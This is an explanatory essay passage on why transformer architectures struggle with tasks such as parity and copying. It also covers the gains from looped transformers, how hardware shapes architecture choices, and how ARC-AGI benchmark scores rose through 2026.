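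Attention makes it hard for a transformer to compute highly sensitive functions such as parity, where changing any one token flips the answer. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 others, changing one of them alters the average by about a thousandth, and the network has to magnify that difference to flip its answer. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long inputs, weights that do this lie in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss, so a slight random change to them ruins the result. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such weights, and weights that work at one length are unlikely to work at a greater one. This doesn't prove that training must fail, and transformers do learn parity on short strings.

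The theory also explains why written steps help. If the model writes "odd" or "even" after each bit, each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so the hard function becomes a series of easy ones.

Copying is much less sensitive than parity, but Transformers can struggle with it too. Teney and colleagues trained Transformers to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, and the standard design failed completely on longer ones. ALiBi, a way of encoding position that lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows, gave some accuracy on slightly longer sequences. The researchers then tuned the shapes of the non-linear functions in the ALiBi version on lengths up to 15, while still training the weights only on lengths up to 10. The tuned networks did better on sequences of 16 to 20 tokens, but were still far from perfect. At least part of the failure therefore comes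 from an unsuitable built-in bias, which a person or a program can improve without adding weights.

### Whether the best biases for different tasks are compatible

The copying test is part of a larger experiment from July 2026. Each learned function was a spline, a line made of straight segments whose corners can move during training. For each task, Teney and colleagues first trained weights and splines together, reserving part of the data, for example a fifth, for the splines alone. Several networks with different random starts shared the same splines, so that the shapes wouldn't suit just one network. The researchers then froze the splines and trained new networks from scratch, on either the same task or a different one.

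On single tasks, tuning improved more than learning speed. On nested arithmetic, the standard Transformer fitted its training data perfectly but still made mistakes on new problems, and the tuned design fixed this. On some tasks, the speed at which standard networks learned depended on their random start, while tuned ones consistently learned quickly. Narrowing a network also reduced its accuracy less when it had the tuned functions.

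These gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between close relatives such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. The gains on language were smaller but carried over much better. On simple children's stories, the tuned designs changed accuracy at predicting the next token by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points, depending on the size of the network. The advantage was larger early in training. Code gained somewhat more than prose, perhaps because it has more systematic structure. Softmax also seems to be a good choice for language, since a trainable function that started out identical to it barely changed during training.

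Teney and colleagues leave open whether this loss of generality is inevitable. They tuned each design to a single very narrow task and didn't try tuning one design to several tasks at once. So their evidence doesn't establish that every gain on one task must be offset by a loss on another, as a reading based on the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the differences may vanish with more data.

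The results make it hard to believe that the standard Transformer is the best possible learner for arithmetic. But a language model that is bad at adding in one pass can write out the carries or run a short program, so for many purposes the architecture's poor fit to arithmetic does little more than increase the computation needed.

### Paying for the same operation many times

Each round of combining swaps in pairs uses the same operation. A standard Transformer's layers don't share weights, so it would have to learn that operation separately in each layer, with at least 20 copies for 20 rounds. A looped Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it could learn the operation once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that such a network can solve the cup problem at every length if the number of loops grows with log n.

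In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) tested how far depth can substitute for weights. On artificial problems such as addition, a network of k layers looped L times did nearly as well as an ordinary network with k × L layers, and much better than one with k layers. Looped language models were competitive with much larger ordinary ones on many reasoning tests. So at least for some kinds of reasoning, a network doesn't need separate weights for every layer.

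Twelve layers looped twice have fewer weights than 24 ordinary layers but take about as many operations. Gong and colleagues try to reduce this computation by looping only when it helps. With their method, SHIFT, they train an ordinary Transformer until its progress stalls and its training is stable, then convert it to a looped one and continue training. They report that the resulting network performs about as well on reasoning as one looped from the start, with less computation.

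SHIFT draws on the conjecture that looping keeps gradient descent from getting stuck in a flat region. The evidence is the measured curvature of the loss around the current weights, which shows how sharply the loss rises in different directions. In the ordinary network, the curvature hardly changed after the beginning of training. In the looped one, it first flattened, then became more varied, and finally settled. SHIFT doesn't really need the conjecture, though, because both networks learn the easy patterns equally well, and loops would only add computation during that phase.

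Looping also lets a model use more computation on harder questions. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) trained a model of 3.5 billion weights with a varying number of loops. After training, running it with more loops improved its answers on reasoning tests. A standard Transformer can get a similar benefit only by writing more text. For 1,000 swaps, that could take 1,000 passes through the network, while a looped model might need about ten loops.

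### The hardware lottery

The feedback that lets an LSTM follow the cups also makes it run badly on graphics chips. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of their time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large parallel calculations the networks require. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later others did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

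Hooker worried that specialised chips would make it harder to change research direction. A new chip took two or three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and companies build chips for the networks that people already use. An idea that needs different operations runs slowly on those chips, so few people work on it, and companies have no reason to build hardware for it.

Current designs show traces of this, such as the limit Moonshot put on how fast Kimi K3's memory can fade. Teney and colleagues say their learned functions have no direct practical use for language because standard components compute faster. They also describe approximations that would remove this problem.

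But lock-in is not complete. Most of the 2026 model releases that Tan and colleagues counted were hybrids, and some of these consist mostly of recurrent layers. The recurrence still in use is mainly the kind that researchers could rewrite as large matrix multiplications. The leading open-weight models still do not use the original LSTM's feedback. Researchers have therefore tried alternatives, but under conditions that favour designs suited to the available chips.

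It's hard to say how much anyone has lost by this, because Hooker's claim is about ideas that were never properly tested, and testing it would require spending as much on one of them as companies have spent on Transformers. Lock-in may also be weakening. AI agents helped rewrite the factoring software for graphics chips in 2026, and the same help should make it easier to try an architecture that existing software doesn't support, although it can't change which computations the chips do well.

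### ARC-AGI and missing human knowledge

An architecture might also lack assumptions about the world that people start with. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles around such assumptions in 2019. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a fair comparison between people and machines must fix what both know beforehand. The puzzles therefore assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have very early. It includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects persist and hold together, that agents pursue goals, and that things can be counted.

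Nothing in a Transformer's architecture specifies objects or goals, but scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, to 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lack of built-in objects and goals were a serious barrier, scores should have stayed low however much the models trained.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments that the solver has to explore. The ARC Prize Foundation reported at the version's launch in March 2026 that people could solve all of the environments. The November figures come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the foundation's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

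| Date | Model | Test setup | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | leading models at launch | as launched | under 1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

The 100% isn't comparable with Claude's 79%, because only the OpenAI model had a setup made for it. When both used the same setup, Claude scored higher. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores shows that a low score can come from how a test connects to a model rather than from something the model lacks.

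The rise from under 1% to 70% or more in eight months is strong evidence that missing core knowledge wasn't a lasting barrier. The models either learned something that serves the same purpose or found another way to solve the problems. Probably no one achieved this by writing rules about objects into the architecture, though neither company discloses enough to rule it out.

The scores don't show that the models learn as efficiently as a child. Chollet himself argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, and a company that knows a test's format can generate many practice environments. A child who succeeds at one of these games has had only a few years of experience and has probably never seen anything like it. If a better architecture could bring models closer to a child's efficiency, then current architectures limit how efficiently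 models learn, not what they can eventually learn.
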